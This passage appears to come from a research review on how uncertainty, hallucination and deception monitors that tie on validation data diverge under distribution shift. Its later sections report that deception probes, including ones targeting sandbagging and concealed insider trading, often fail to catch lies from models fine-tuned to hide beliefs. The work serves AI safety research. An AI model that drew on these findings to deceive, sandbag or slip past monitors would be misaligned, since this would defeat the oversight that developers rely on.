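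Noise in the validation scores of tied models is enough to produce a weak correlation in the second check. Validation can still be useful for comparing a good monitor with a poor one. Across wide ranges of models, researchers have often found that those with higher in-distribution accuracy are also more accurate on other distributions, a pattern called accuracy on the line.

The pattern is less reassuring than it looks. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that it often comes from averaging over very different kinds of new examples. They used a search method to pick out subsets of similar examples where it does not hold. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the pattern to the test sets, many of which do not change the surface cue in a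 way that hurts a model relying on it. For the two-feature monitor, every w would pass again on questions about a new topic if hallucinations there still happened to be long, so the test set would fail to separate the candidates despite being out-of-distribution.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known demonstration with language is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is tiny by current standards, to decide whether one sentence implies another. They did this 100 times from the same pre-trained model, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

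All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on validation data from the same source. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of cases.

In the training data, a sentence made entirely of words from another sentence is usually implied by it, so a model can learn to use this overlap as a cue. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies were fairly consistent on most other categories of test sentence, including those where the cue gives the right answer. Their accuracy varied mainly when the sentences shared their words but one did not imply the other.

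Even the best of the hundred copies did not do very well on the swapped sentences, given that guessing would get 50%. In terms of the two-feature monitor, w varied a lot between runs but never came close to 1.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT. They pre-trained five copies from scratch and fine-tuned each 20 times. Validation accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on the full set of tricky sentences was 0.07. Results on other difficult tests also varied, and a model that did well on one often did no better than average on another. Validation accuracy was more informative for sentences with spelling mistakes, where the correlation was about 0.4.

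### Newer results on what the seed decides

Several newer experiments start from data that fit two rules equally well. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and proper nesting, or had neither property. A model could therefore learn to compare the counts or check the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on validation data. On strings like "))((", which have equal numbers but bad nesting, one cluster of models accepted nearly all of the strings and another rejected most of them.

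Models in a third, smaller cluster classified the new strings by their first symbol alone. They cannot have been using that rule on the validation data, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the rule early in training, then learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. If they are right, a tied model can fall back on a rule that no in-distribution test would reveal, because the model does not follow it on in-distribution data.

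The number of layers also mattered. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three could learn either rule. If a team's candidates all share one design, they may behave similarly because that design prevents them from learning the better solution.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found similar clusters in small language models trained to turn statements into questions. An English speaker turns "The dog that has eaten is sleeping" into a question by moving "is" to the front, but a model could also learn to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, here "has". The training questions were compatible with both rules. With 80 seeds per design, most of the six-layer models scored 100% on sentences where the two rules give different questions, and some scored 0%. Smaller three-layer models clustered around 70%. The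 larger models applied a rule more consistently, but the seed still influenced which rule they learned. Because an average over such models doesn't describe any of them, a team should look at each candidate's result separately.

More data or a larger model did remove the split in another of their experiments. They reset the last attention layer and output layer of small Qwen2.5 models and retrained them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to answer in the required format and others never did. All 80 copies learned it when the share was above 20%. At 10%, all copies of a model three times the size learned it too. Unlike in the grammar experiment, the extra examples contained the information the models needed.

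Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, using images with a coloured corner pixel that always indicated the answer. In many runs, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a long time before a lasting gap opened, while 84 runs in one batch never developed one. When a developer stops training can therefore affect which solution the model has. A simple classifier that tracked measures such as confidence and loss over the previous 100 steps predicted whether a gap would open in the next 200. It was right 71–74% of the time on new runs of the same network, where guessing would give 50%, but only 58% on another type of network.

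The designers of these artificial tasks made the cue perfect on purpose, but a speech recognition experiment suggests that the same thing happens with ordinary data. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a 2-billion-parameter speech model with 460 hours of audiobook recordings, using six random seeds. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The version with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest error rate on Common Voice.

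All six versions started from identical weights, so the seed could change only the order of the training examples and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training, a technique called dropout. When the researchers turned dropout off, 78% of the spread remained on their main measure, which compares error rates between ethnic groups. The order of the training examples is probably enough to change how a model treats unfamiliar speakers, although small differences in how graphics chips add up numbers may also have contributed.

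Some of the spread on Common Voice comes from its difficulty. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Ginjala and colleagues also found a smaller effect with an 8-billion-parameter model, where three seeds differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

More training data did not reliably make the versions more alike. Increasing the clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours multiplied the spread on the main measure by 1.37. Training on 960 hours, which included harder recordings, weakened the seed's influence on most measures but did not eliminate it. The researchers could not tell whether the variety or the extra volume was responsible. Their estimates of the spread are also rough because they used only six seeds.

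Probes trained with different seeds can also perform similarly on familiar data but differently on new data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes probes that estimate whether a language model's answer is correct, tested on 11 models with three seeds each. The standard deviation of AUROC across seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of the 11 models. On a different dataset, it was about 0.20 for two of the models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. The seeds also determined which examples went into training, so some of that variation may come from the data rather than from how the probe was fitted. A team that trained one probe and tested it only on familiar questions would not have seen this variation.

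## How far do tied hallucination and uncertainty detectors diverge?

The clearest published example involves three uncertainty probes for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When Stacey and colleagues trained and tested the three designs on short-answer questions from the same datasets, all of them scored 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When they trained the same designs on summaries and tested them on the same questions, the scores fell to 0.35, 0.16 and −0.27, the last of which is worse than a random ordering of the answers.

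### How the experiment works

The scale is the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. Suppose an operator withholds the answers that a monitor rates as least certain. As the operator withholds more of them, the average correctness of the remaining answers traces a curve, and a better monitor has a larger area under it. PRR compares that area with the areas for random rejection and for an oracle that always withholds the worst answers first:

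PRR = (area for the monitor − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random)

Suppose a monitor ranks two right answers and two wrong ones, from least to most certain, as wrong, right, wrong, right. If the least certain answers are rejected first, average correctness is 0.5 at the start, 0.667 after one rejection, 0.5 after two and 1 after three. The mean of these four values, a simple stand-in for the area, is 0.667. The oracle gets 0.5, 0.667, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.792, and random rejection stays at 0.5 on average. The PRR is the monitor's gain over random rejection divided by the oracle's gain, which is 0.167/0.292, or 0.57. The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.75, so the two scales are not interchangeable.

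PRR also works with partly correct answers. Stacey and colleagues mostly measured correctness with AlignScore, a small language model that rates from 0 to 1 how well an answer agrees with a reference answer.

The ProbeDrift framework has six test sets. Three of them (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA) have answers of about two words. The other three have outputs of about 37 words. Of these, PubmedQA contains medical research questions, while XSum and CNN/DailyMail contain news articles to summarise. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B.

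The test questions stay the same throughout, and only the training examples change. For the short-answer tests, they come from one of five sources:

- the same dataset as the test questions
- nine other datasets, with 200 examples from each ("leave-one-out")
- MedQUAD, a single set of medical questions
- three sets of summaries, with 600 examples from each
- SamSum, a single set of dialogue summaries

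These are the average PRRs on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Same dataset | Nine others | Medical questions | Three summary sets | One summary set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Uhead, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
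| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes as input the activations at one layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. Uhead is a small Transformer that takes as input token probabilities and attention weights, which determine how much the language model draws on each earlier token. Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities. HUQ-SATMD combines sequence probability with a measure of how far the answer's activations are from those of training examples.

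Each number in a probe's row comes from a separately trained probe, so the tie is between designs rather than three finished monitors. A developer who trained on summaries would also validate on summaries, where the tied designs might have scored differently, though probably not by much. On the three datasets with longer outputs, two of which consist of summaries, their in-distribution scores were 0.32, 0.31 and 0.27.

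The main results also come from a single random seed. Stacey and colleagues repeated some of the SAPLMA runs with five seeds. When SAPLMA was trained on summaries and tested on SciQ, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.10 for the middle layer and 0.18 for the last layer. The original last-layer run scored −0.33, but the five-seed average was −0.02. Averaging over three datasets reduced the middle-layer standard deviation to 0.05. The 0.62 gap between middle-layer SAPLMA and two-layer Uhead looks too large to be due to chance, and two-layer Uhead also fell to −0.31 on Gemma-2-9B. The 0.19 gap between SAPLMA and one-layer Uhead could more easily be due to chance.

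The five sources also can't be ranked cleanly by distance. SAPLMA did better after training on three sets of summaries than on one set of medical questions, even though the medical questions are nominally the same task as the test. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes in task, domain, answer length, difficulty and variety.

### The candidate that a narrow margin leaves out

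Sequence probability scored 0.57 in-distribution on Llama-3.1-8B, slightly below the three tied probes. A team choosing among the methods published before the study would drop it with a tie margin of 0.02 but keep it with a margin of 0.06. With the smaller margin, the team would keep the three probes and one other method at 0.61. The best of those four scored only 0.35 after training on the three sets of summaries.

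Of the methods that use training data, only two beat sequence probability under any of the four shifts on either language model, and both build on it. In the leave-one-out setting on Llama-3.1-8B, HUQ-SATMD reached 0.59 and a new hybrid from Stacey and colleagues reached 0.61. HUQ-SATMD fell to −0.14 after training on medical questions alone, so a team that tested only a mild shift could have picked it without seeing this failure.

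On Gemma-2-9B, even the narrow margin would have included sequence probability. Six of the older methods scored between 0.64 and 0.66 in-distribution. After training on the three sets of summaries, their scores ranged from −0.31 to 0.64, and sequence probability scored highest.

The comparison favors sequence probability, though, because it needs no training, so a change in training data cannot affect its score. The score still varies with the test data. On Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.45 on CoQA to 0.69 on TriviaQA, and averaged −0.01 on the longer outputs. A team could rely on sequence probability only if they expected short answers. Stacey and colleagues' hybrid has the same weakness, because it relies more on sequence probability as inputs move away from the training data.

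### Choices that hardly change the validation score

Stacey and colleagues studied what makes a probe robust by starting from SAPLMA and varying one design choice at a time. They averaged the results over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA.

The clearest tie was between two probes that pool the answer's tokens differently. On average across Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, a probe that reads the mean of the tokens scored 0.58 in-distribution, and one that reads only the last token scored 0.57. When trained on other tasks, they scored 0.25 and 0.09. A probe that reads a random token scored 0.42 in-distribution and 0.20 across tasks, so choosing between it and the last-token probe by in-distribution score would have favored the one that does worse across tasks.

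The researchers repeated the comparison between the mean and the last token on six language models. The mean scored higher across tasks on all six, although the scores on Falcon-7B were close, at 0.20 and 0.19. Both methods averaged 0.27 in the milder leave-one-out setting, so that test would not have separated them.

The choice of layer shows up a little more clearly in-distribution. These are averages over the same six models:

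| Layer | Same dataset | Leave-one-out | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 before the middle | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 8 after the middle | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 12 after the middle | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The last layer scores only 0.04 below the middle layer on familiar data, but a quarter as high as the middle layer across tasks. Stacey and colleagues conclude that middle layers are more robust, except on Qwen-2.5-3B, where the middle layer scored 0.03 across tasks and the layer eight steps later scored 0.20.

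Validation scores were a decent guide to performance in the shifted settings, even though the differences between layers were often small. For Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-3B, the layer with the highest in-distribution score was also the best one in both shifted settings. For the other three models, it was always close to the best.

In-distribution tests would have been less useful for choosing the probe's input. Probes on middle-layer activations scored 0.58 in-distribution, and probes on attention to the previous token scored 0.54. The two remained almost level in the leave-one-out setting, at 0.29 and 0.28, but scored 0.25 and 0.13 across tasks. The type of classifier mattered less, although some linear probes were less robust.

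The source of the labels can change which probe appears to be better in the first place. Stacey and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either AlignScore's ratings or verdicts from GPT-5, then used both to score the results. On short answers, with AlignScore as the yardstick, the two kinds of probe were close in-distribution (0.69 and 0.66) and across tasks (0.35 and 0.36). On PubmedQA, the in-distribution scores were:

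| Training labels | Scored by AlignScore | Scored by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | −0.08 | 0.69 |

Each probe wins by a wide margin on the labels it was trained on. This may be partly because AlignScore gives low ratings to bare "yes" or "no" answers in this dataset. A probe can then score well by detecting short answers, a surface cue that the labels introduced.

Stacey and colleagues checked both sources of labels against human preferences, but only on 50 pairs of outputs per dataset, all judged by one of the researchers. For XSum summaries, agreement was 0.32 for AlignScore and 0.52 for GPT-5, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is none, but the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. A team that monitors long answers therefore has to decide which labels to trust before it can say which candidates are tied.

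### When no candidate works

On the longer outputs, with AlignScore labels, no method scored above 0.12 under any shift on either model, and many scored below zero. Choosing carefully among these methods would have gained almost nothing.

Obeso and colleagues' hallucination detector, trained on 10,000 examples, did no better, averaging −0.02 on the longer outputs from Llama-3.1-8B. However, Stacey and colleagues had to treat each output as a single item, whereas Obeso and colleagues built the detector to check names and dates one by one.

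The activations still contain information about correctness after the shift, since probes trained on each dataset separately can find some of it. But the relationship between activations and correctness changes. Stacey and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions, chosen to predict AlignScore on the training data, and measured the rank correlation between prediction and AlignScore on the test data. For TriviaQA, the correlation was 0.54 when the training data came from TriviaQA and 0.27 when they came from summaries. For PubmedQA, it fell from 0.35 to −0.09.

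Doubling or quadrupling the training data did not reliably help, but better labels might. When GPT-5 supplied both the training labels and the reference labels for evaluation, a probe trained on summaries scored 0.46 on PubmedQA, compared with 0.06 for one trained on AlignScore's ratings. This comparison covers only one dataset and one language model. All the models in the study have 9 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how far these numbers apply to the much larger models that companies deploy.

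### Nineteen features and a different winner

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar question about what a probe should read. It compares 19 features, usually with a linear probe, on five language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The seven datasets come in three formats: short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. Each probe was tested on its own dataset, on others in the same format, and on those in the other formats.

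The first column of AUROCs below is an average over all five models, while the other two cover only Qwen-3-8B, so small differences between the first two columns mean little.

| Feature | Same dataset | Same format | Other formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention plus token probability | 0.820 | 0.778 | 0.567 |
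| Activations, last token and layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The lookback ratio measures how much attention goes to the prompt compared with the answer so far. It came second on familiar data and first on new datasets in the same format, but dropped almost to chance when the format changed. The top five features differ by at most 0.016 in the first column and 0.11 in the last.

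Internal variance reduces an answer to three numbers. Two measure how much the activations differ between layers, and the third is the average entropy of the next-token predictions. On familiar data, internal variance scores about 0.07 below the leaders, so any reasonable tie margin would exclude it. But when the format changed, it beat every other raw or attention feature in the table by at least 0.106 on Qwen-3-8B. Whether it is the better choice depends on how likely the format is to change.

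Two results are reasons not to adopt internal variance everywhere. On Gemma-3-12B, activations and attention again lost much of their lead, but the order of the features was substantially different. Also, a probe on just one of the numbers in internal variance appeared to improve when the data changed, with its AUROC rising from 0.529 on familiar data to 0.661 on other formats. Srey and colleagues explain that a linear probe on a single number mostly learns whether high values indicate right or wrong answers. Probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite rules and ranked the same answers in roughly reverse order. Some of internal variance's lead may be just as sensitive to the choice of training data.

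In another experiment, differences between probes on familiar data disappeared after the shift. Srey and colleagues trained probes for Qwen-3-8B on 256 labelled claims from biographies, then tested them on eight other sets of claims about subjects such as books, cities and films. Four of these probes had AUROCs from 0.639 to 0.782 on biographies. On the other sets they averaged between 0.620 and 0.641, with standard errors of about 0.01, and the probe that had done best on biographies no longer had an advantage. Energy, an untrained score based on the model's raw outputs for each possible next token, had an AUROC of only 0.542 on biographies but averaged 0.684 on the other sets.

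Part of this change could come from the labels, because the language model that judged the claims had reference texts for the original biographies but not for the other sets.

### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that the designs that lead on familiar data can perform very differently from each other when the task or format changes. Averaged activations also held up better than last-token activations in both, although Srey and colleagues changed the layers at the same time. The studies differ on what a team should use instead.

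In ProbeDrift, Stacey and colleagues found that the lookback ratio was weak even in distribution, with a PRR of 0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B, but it was one of the best features for Srey and colleagues. Stacey and colleagues fitted a linear regression to AlignScore's graded ratings, while Srey and colleagues trained a classifier on right and wrong answers. This difference may account for some of the gap, but neither study tested it.

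In ProbeDrift, sequence probability was hard to beat on short answers after a distribution shift. A feature with nearly the same name had an in-distribution AUROC of only 0.572 in Srey and colleagues' study, but it is a different quantity. They average the highest token probability at each step and train a probe on the result, so a long answer with one very doubtful token can still look confident. Sequence probability multiplies the token probabilities, so that one token can lower the whole score.

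These studies do not show whether middle-layer activations or internal variance transfers better, because Srey and colleagues did not include a feature that reads only the middle layer and ProbeDrift did not include internal variance.

They also rate AlignScore differently. Srey and colleagues counted an answer as correct if AlignScore gave it at least 0.5, and on 100 SciQ answers this method agreed with a human 60% of the time. Their language-model judge, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, agreed 94% of the time. Stacey and colleagues found AlignScore about as good as GPT-5 on SciQ, but they compared pairs of answers and left out the 81% of pairs for which the human had no preference. AlignScore may rank clearly different answers well but have no sensible cutoff between right and wrong.

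### Ties that come from the benchmark

Detectors sometimes tie at the top of a leaderboard because they can all exploit the same flaw in the test. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found such a flaw in RAGTruth, a widely used dataset of answers based on supplied documents. Its hallucination rates differ by task. People marked 86% of Llama-2-7B's outputs as hallucinated when the task was turning structured data into text, compared with 52% for answering questions and 46% for summarising.

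A rule that flags every data-to-text output and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712. Four published detectors scored between 0.704 (SAPLMA) and 0.746.

This crude rule can score so well because AUROC compares hallucinated and sound answers from different tasks. If the tasks were equally common, the rates above would mean that 47% of hallucinated answers but only 12% of sound ones came from data-to-text. The rule would rank a pair correctly when only the hallucinated answer came from that task, and would tie when both answers or neither did. With ties counted as half, its AUROC would be 0.5 + (0.47 − 0.12)/2, or about 0.67, even though it uses no information about an answer except its task.

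Scoring each task separately removes this advantage. One version of ReDeEP, the strongest of the published detectors, scored 0.732 overall but 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-text. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recognise the data-to-text prompts from the language model's activations, and it made no ranking errors. Probes can therefore easily read the task, though this does not prove that the detectors rely on it. When they moved ReDeEP, SAPLMA and three simpler methods from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, all five scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

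*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 hallucination detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B. On HaluEval, where the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer, two methods had a perfect AUROC of 1.00, and DRIFT, the researchers' own probe for reading changes between layers, reached 0.96. But a baseline that only compares the words of the answers reached 0.98, so the gap between 0.96 and 1.00 doesn't show which method is better at detecting hallucinations. When the language model had to write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

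The same paper reports three probes tied at 0.91 on HaluBench, where the word-based baseline reached 0.77. Its text and tables conflict on several results outside HaluEval, including that baseline, so this tie is harder to interpret. Still, any team can easily check its validation set before comparing candidates by scoring a rule that uses only the task, the answer's length or its words. If the rule ties with the candidates, the validation set needs fixing before the comparison.

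### Consistent answers and correct ones

Even without a flaw of this kind, a validation set can fail to show what an uncertainty score measures. Answers that change when someone rewords the question are often wrong, so a detector of unstable answers can look like a detector of false ones.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured consistency separately from accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They gave 16 older language models each question in several equivalent forms, for example with the options reordered. They called an answer consistent if two random versions of the prompt produced the same choice at least 80% of the time. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time. However, Llama-2-13B-Chat changed its answer depending on the prompt for 61% of the questions, compared with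 31% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The researchers then averaged the scores from each of four simple uncertainty-based detectors over correct and incorrect answers, and over consistent and inconsistent ones. Using three datasets gave 12 comparisons of each kind, each covering all 16 models. At the 5% level, scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six.

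The pattern across datasets supports a narrower version of Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that such methods detect consistency and not correctness. On TruthfulQA, where most errors are common misconceptions that the models repeat under every prompt, none of the four detectors significantly separated right answers from wrong ones, although all four separated consistent from inconsistent answers. The full conclusion is a little too strong, because half of the correctness tests did find a difference, and a p-value does not measure how well a detector separates single answers. Ganesh and colleagues also did not test trained probes.

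If one monitor tracks uncertainty and another has learned something about truth, the two could therefore tie on a validation set full of unstable guesses but diverge on stable misconceptions. A team can check for this by rewording its validation questions and calculating each monitor's miss rate separately for wrong answers that stay the same and those that change.

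## How far do deception detectors built for the same task diverge?

In an early study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B that had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests such as concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in an evaluation). Other researchers have since applied the same method to other kinds of lie, with results ranging from nearly perfect to far worse than guessing.

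In this recipe, each factual sentence appears once after an honest instruction and once after a deceptive one, and a linear probe learns to identify which instruction came before it. The training data therefore contain no lies that the model chose to tell. Natarajan and colleagues followed the recipe with about 200 facts per training set.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the original experiment in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with the 95–99% reported in the original paper. The correction does not affect the AUROCs.

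### Two thousand probes from one recipe

To find out which design choice most affects a probe's performance, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes for Gemma-2-9B with different combinations of instruction pair, facts, tokens and layer. They scored each probe on 150 examples, 50 from each of three deception datasets, and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. They then repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

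| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. Their 57 instruction pairs range from white lies to forged evidence. Seven of the pairs are controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, and nobody would expect a probe trained on those to catch lies. They tried only three layers on Gemma, and a wider range would probably have given the choice of layer a larger share.

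The probe built from the original paper's standard pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. The probe that did best on the small validation set averaged 0.721, only 0.032 more, even though the validation examples came from three of the same ten datasets. Natarajan and colleagues then took the 16 probes whose instructions target a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and picked the best one for each dataset after seeing the results. Those picks averaged 0.797, which is 0.108 more than the standard probe.

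| Test set | Standard probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Doubling down on a lie about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of something | 0.984 | 0.985 |

For nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset reached at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations therefore contain information that separates the lies from the honest answers in each set, though some of it may be surface cues. A team with labelled examples of the lies it expects would do better to train a probe on them than to choose among probes trained on other data.

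The gain of 0.108 is partly luck, because it comes from picking the best of 16 probes on the test data. The smallest dataset has only 54 examples, which gives a standard error of about 0.07 at an AUROC of 0.70. If the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best of 16 equally good probes would appear about 0.06 better than their average by chance.

To check for this, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half, and looked at its rank on the other, using ten random seeds. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, and placed in the top three in 67%. The rank correlation between the halves averaged 0.69, which means many of the differences are real. But the correlation was only 0.20 for the set about doubling down, where the apparent gain was one of the largest. They reported ranks rather than AUROCs for the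 second half, so it is unclear how much of the 0.108 gain a team would get.

The check also requires labelled examples of the lies a team wants to catch. A team that knows only the kind of deception it fears could instead pick the probe named for it. To test this, the researchers generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe ranked in the top three on eight datasets, compared with about three expected by chance, and beat the standard probe on 12.

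The experiment supports the claim that two teams can follow the same recipe, choose sensible instructions, and end up with detectors that perform very differently. It does not show that the 2,000 probes were equally accurate on in-distribution tests, because Natarajan and colleagues do not report how well each probe did on held-out examples of its own training data. Those scores would be hard to compare anyway, since the training data differ from probe to probe. It therefore remains unclear whether ordinary validation would have revealed the difference in performance.

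### Detectors that tie on one test and separate on another

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar, Walter Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, gives better evidence about ties between detectors. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, all written by four open models. A response counts as a lie if the model asserts something that contradicts what it consistently says when it has no reason to lie.

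Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used five of the datasets to test detectors that need no labelled lies. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer the same 30 questions in various roles and averaged the activations for each role. Subtracting the average for a group of honest roles from the average for a group of deceptive ones gives a list of weights, which works like a linear probe. They built several versions from different roles. At the model's middle layer, four of them had these AUROCs:

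| Roles compared | Instruction pairs | Insider trading | Convincing game | Denied knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceivers and honest professionals | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.865 | 0.593 |
| Flatterers and blunt critics | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.167 |
| People who deny or admit what they know | 1.000 | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.919 |
| First and third rows combined | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.912 | 0.912 |

In the last column, denied knowledge, someone asks the model whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and it falsely says no. The four detectors' scores differ by up to 0.75 on this test, and the worst detector here is the best on the convincing game, where the model tries to persuade a user of something it doesn't believe. A team that had only instruction pairs to test on would have no way to choose among the four, and the insider trading set would not help much either.

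The third and fourth detectors are also nearly tied on the average of all five datasets, at 0.894 and 0.899. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt both for other language models. On Gemma-3-27B, the combined version averaged 0.900 and the other 0.484. Testing on instruction pairs would have clearly revealed this gap, since the two scored 0.985 and 0.344 on them. On Qwen2.5-72B, the combined version did worse, averaging 0.441 against 0.668 for the other, although their scores on instruction pairs were close (0.744 and 0.711).

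The choice of layer can matter just as much, despite its small share of the variance in the Gemma experiment. Liars' Bench includes a probe trained on instruction pairs at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, and Al Zami and colleagues trained one in the same way at layer 40. On lies that the model was directly instructed to tell, the layer-20 probe had an AUROC of 0.95 and the layer-40 probe 0.971. On insider trading, the scores were 0.93 and 0.338, and on denied knowledge, 0.12 and 0.936. Despite its 0.936 on denied knowledge, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

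Cooney and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed how a model comes to lie. They compared three detectors: the standard instruction-pair probe, a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and a new probe trained on conversations that end by asking the model whether it lied. When prompts told models to lie, the detectors' median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) was between 0.81 and 0.85. The researchers then fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. On these models, the new probe fell to 0.65 and the two older detectors to 0.52 and 0.50, about the same as guessing.

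A fourth detector, a language model that reads the monitored model's written reasoning, still reached 0.82 on the fine-tuned models. It had an advantage because the researchers had verified the hidden beliefs by finding them in that reasoning.

Detectors sometimes diverge less. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) trained some probes for Llama-3.1-70B on instructed lies and others on spontaneous lies, which the model told because the scenario gave it a reason to. On instructed lies, the two kinds of probe had AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.999. On spontaneous lies, the best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The more realistic training data transferred better in this test, which used one language model and scenarios written by another.

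### Which changes break a detector

The original probes learn from text that researchers supplied as the model's output. Such text is off-policy, meaning that the monitored model did not write it. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026), Nathalie Kirch and colleagues found that probes trained on off-policy text tend to generalise worse. Of the eight behaviours they studied, deception had the largest drop in probe AUROC when the domain changed.

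Training a probe on the model's own lies seems to help. Al Zami and colleagues trained one on 3,285 labelled answers from Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUROC averaged 0.878 across the five Liars' Bench datasets, compared with 0.778 for the same kind of probe trained on instruction pairs. But at the benchmark's strict threshold, average balanced accuracy rose only from 0.626 to 0.630.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study with researchers from Anthropic, also found that training on realistic lies was not enough to make detectors generalize. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight families of open models in 12 settings. In some settings the model lied about facts under pressure, and in others it agreed with a user's mistake, denied an ability or invented a reason for its answer. The detectors were whole models from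 Google's Gemma 3 family, rather than probes, fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie.

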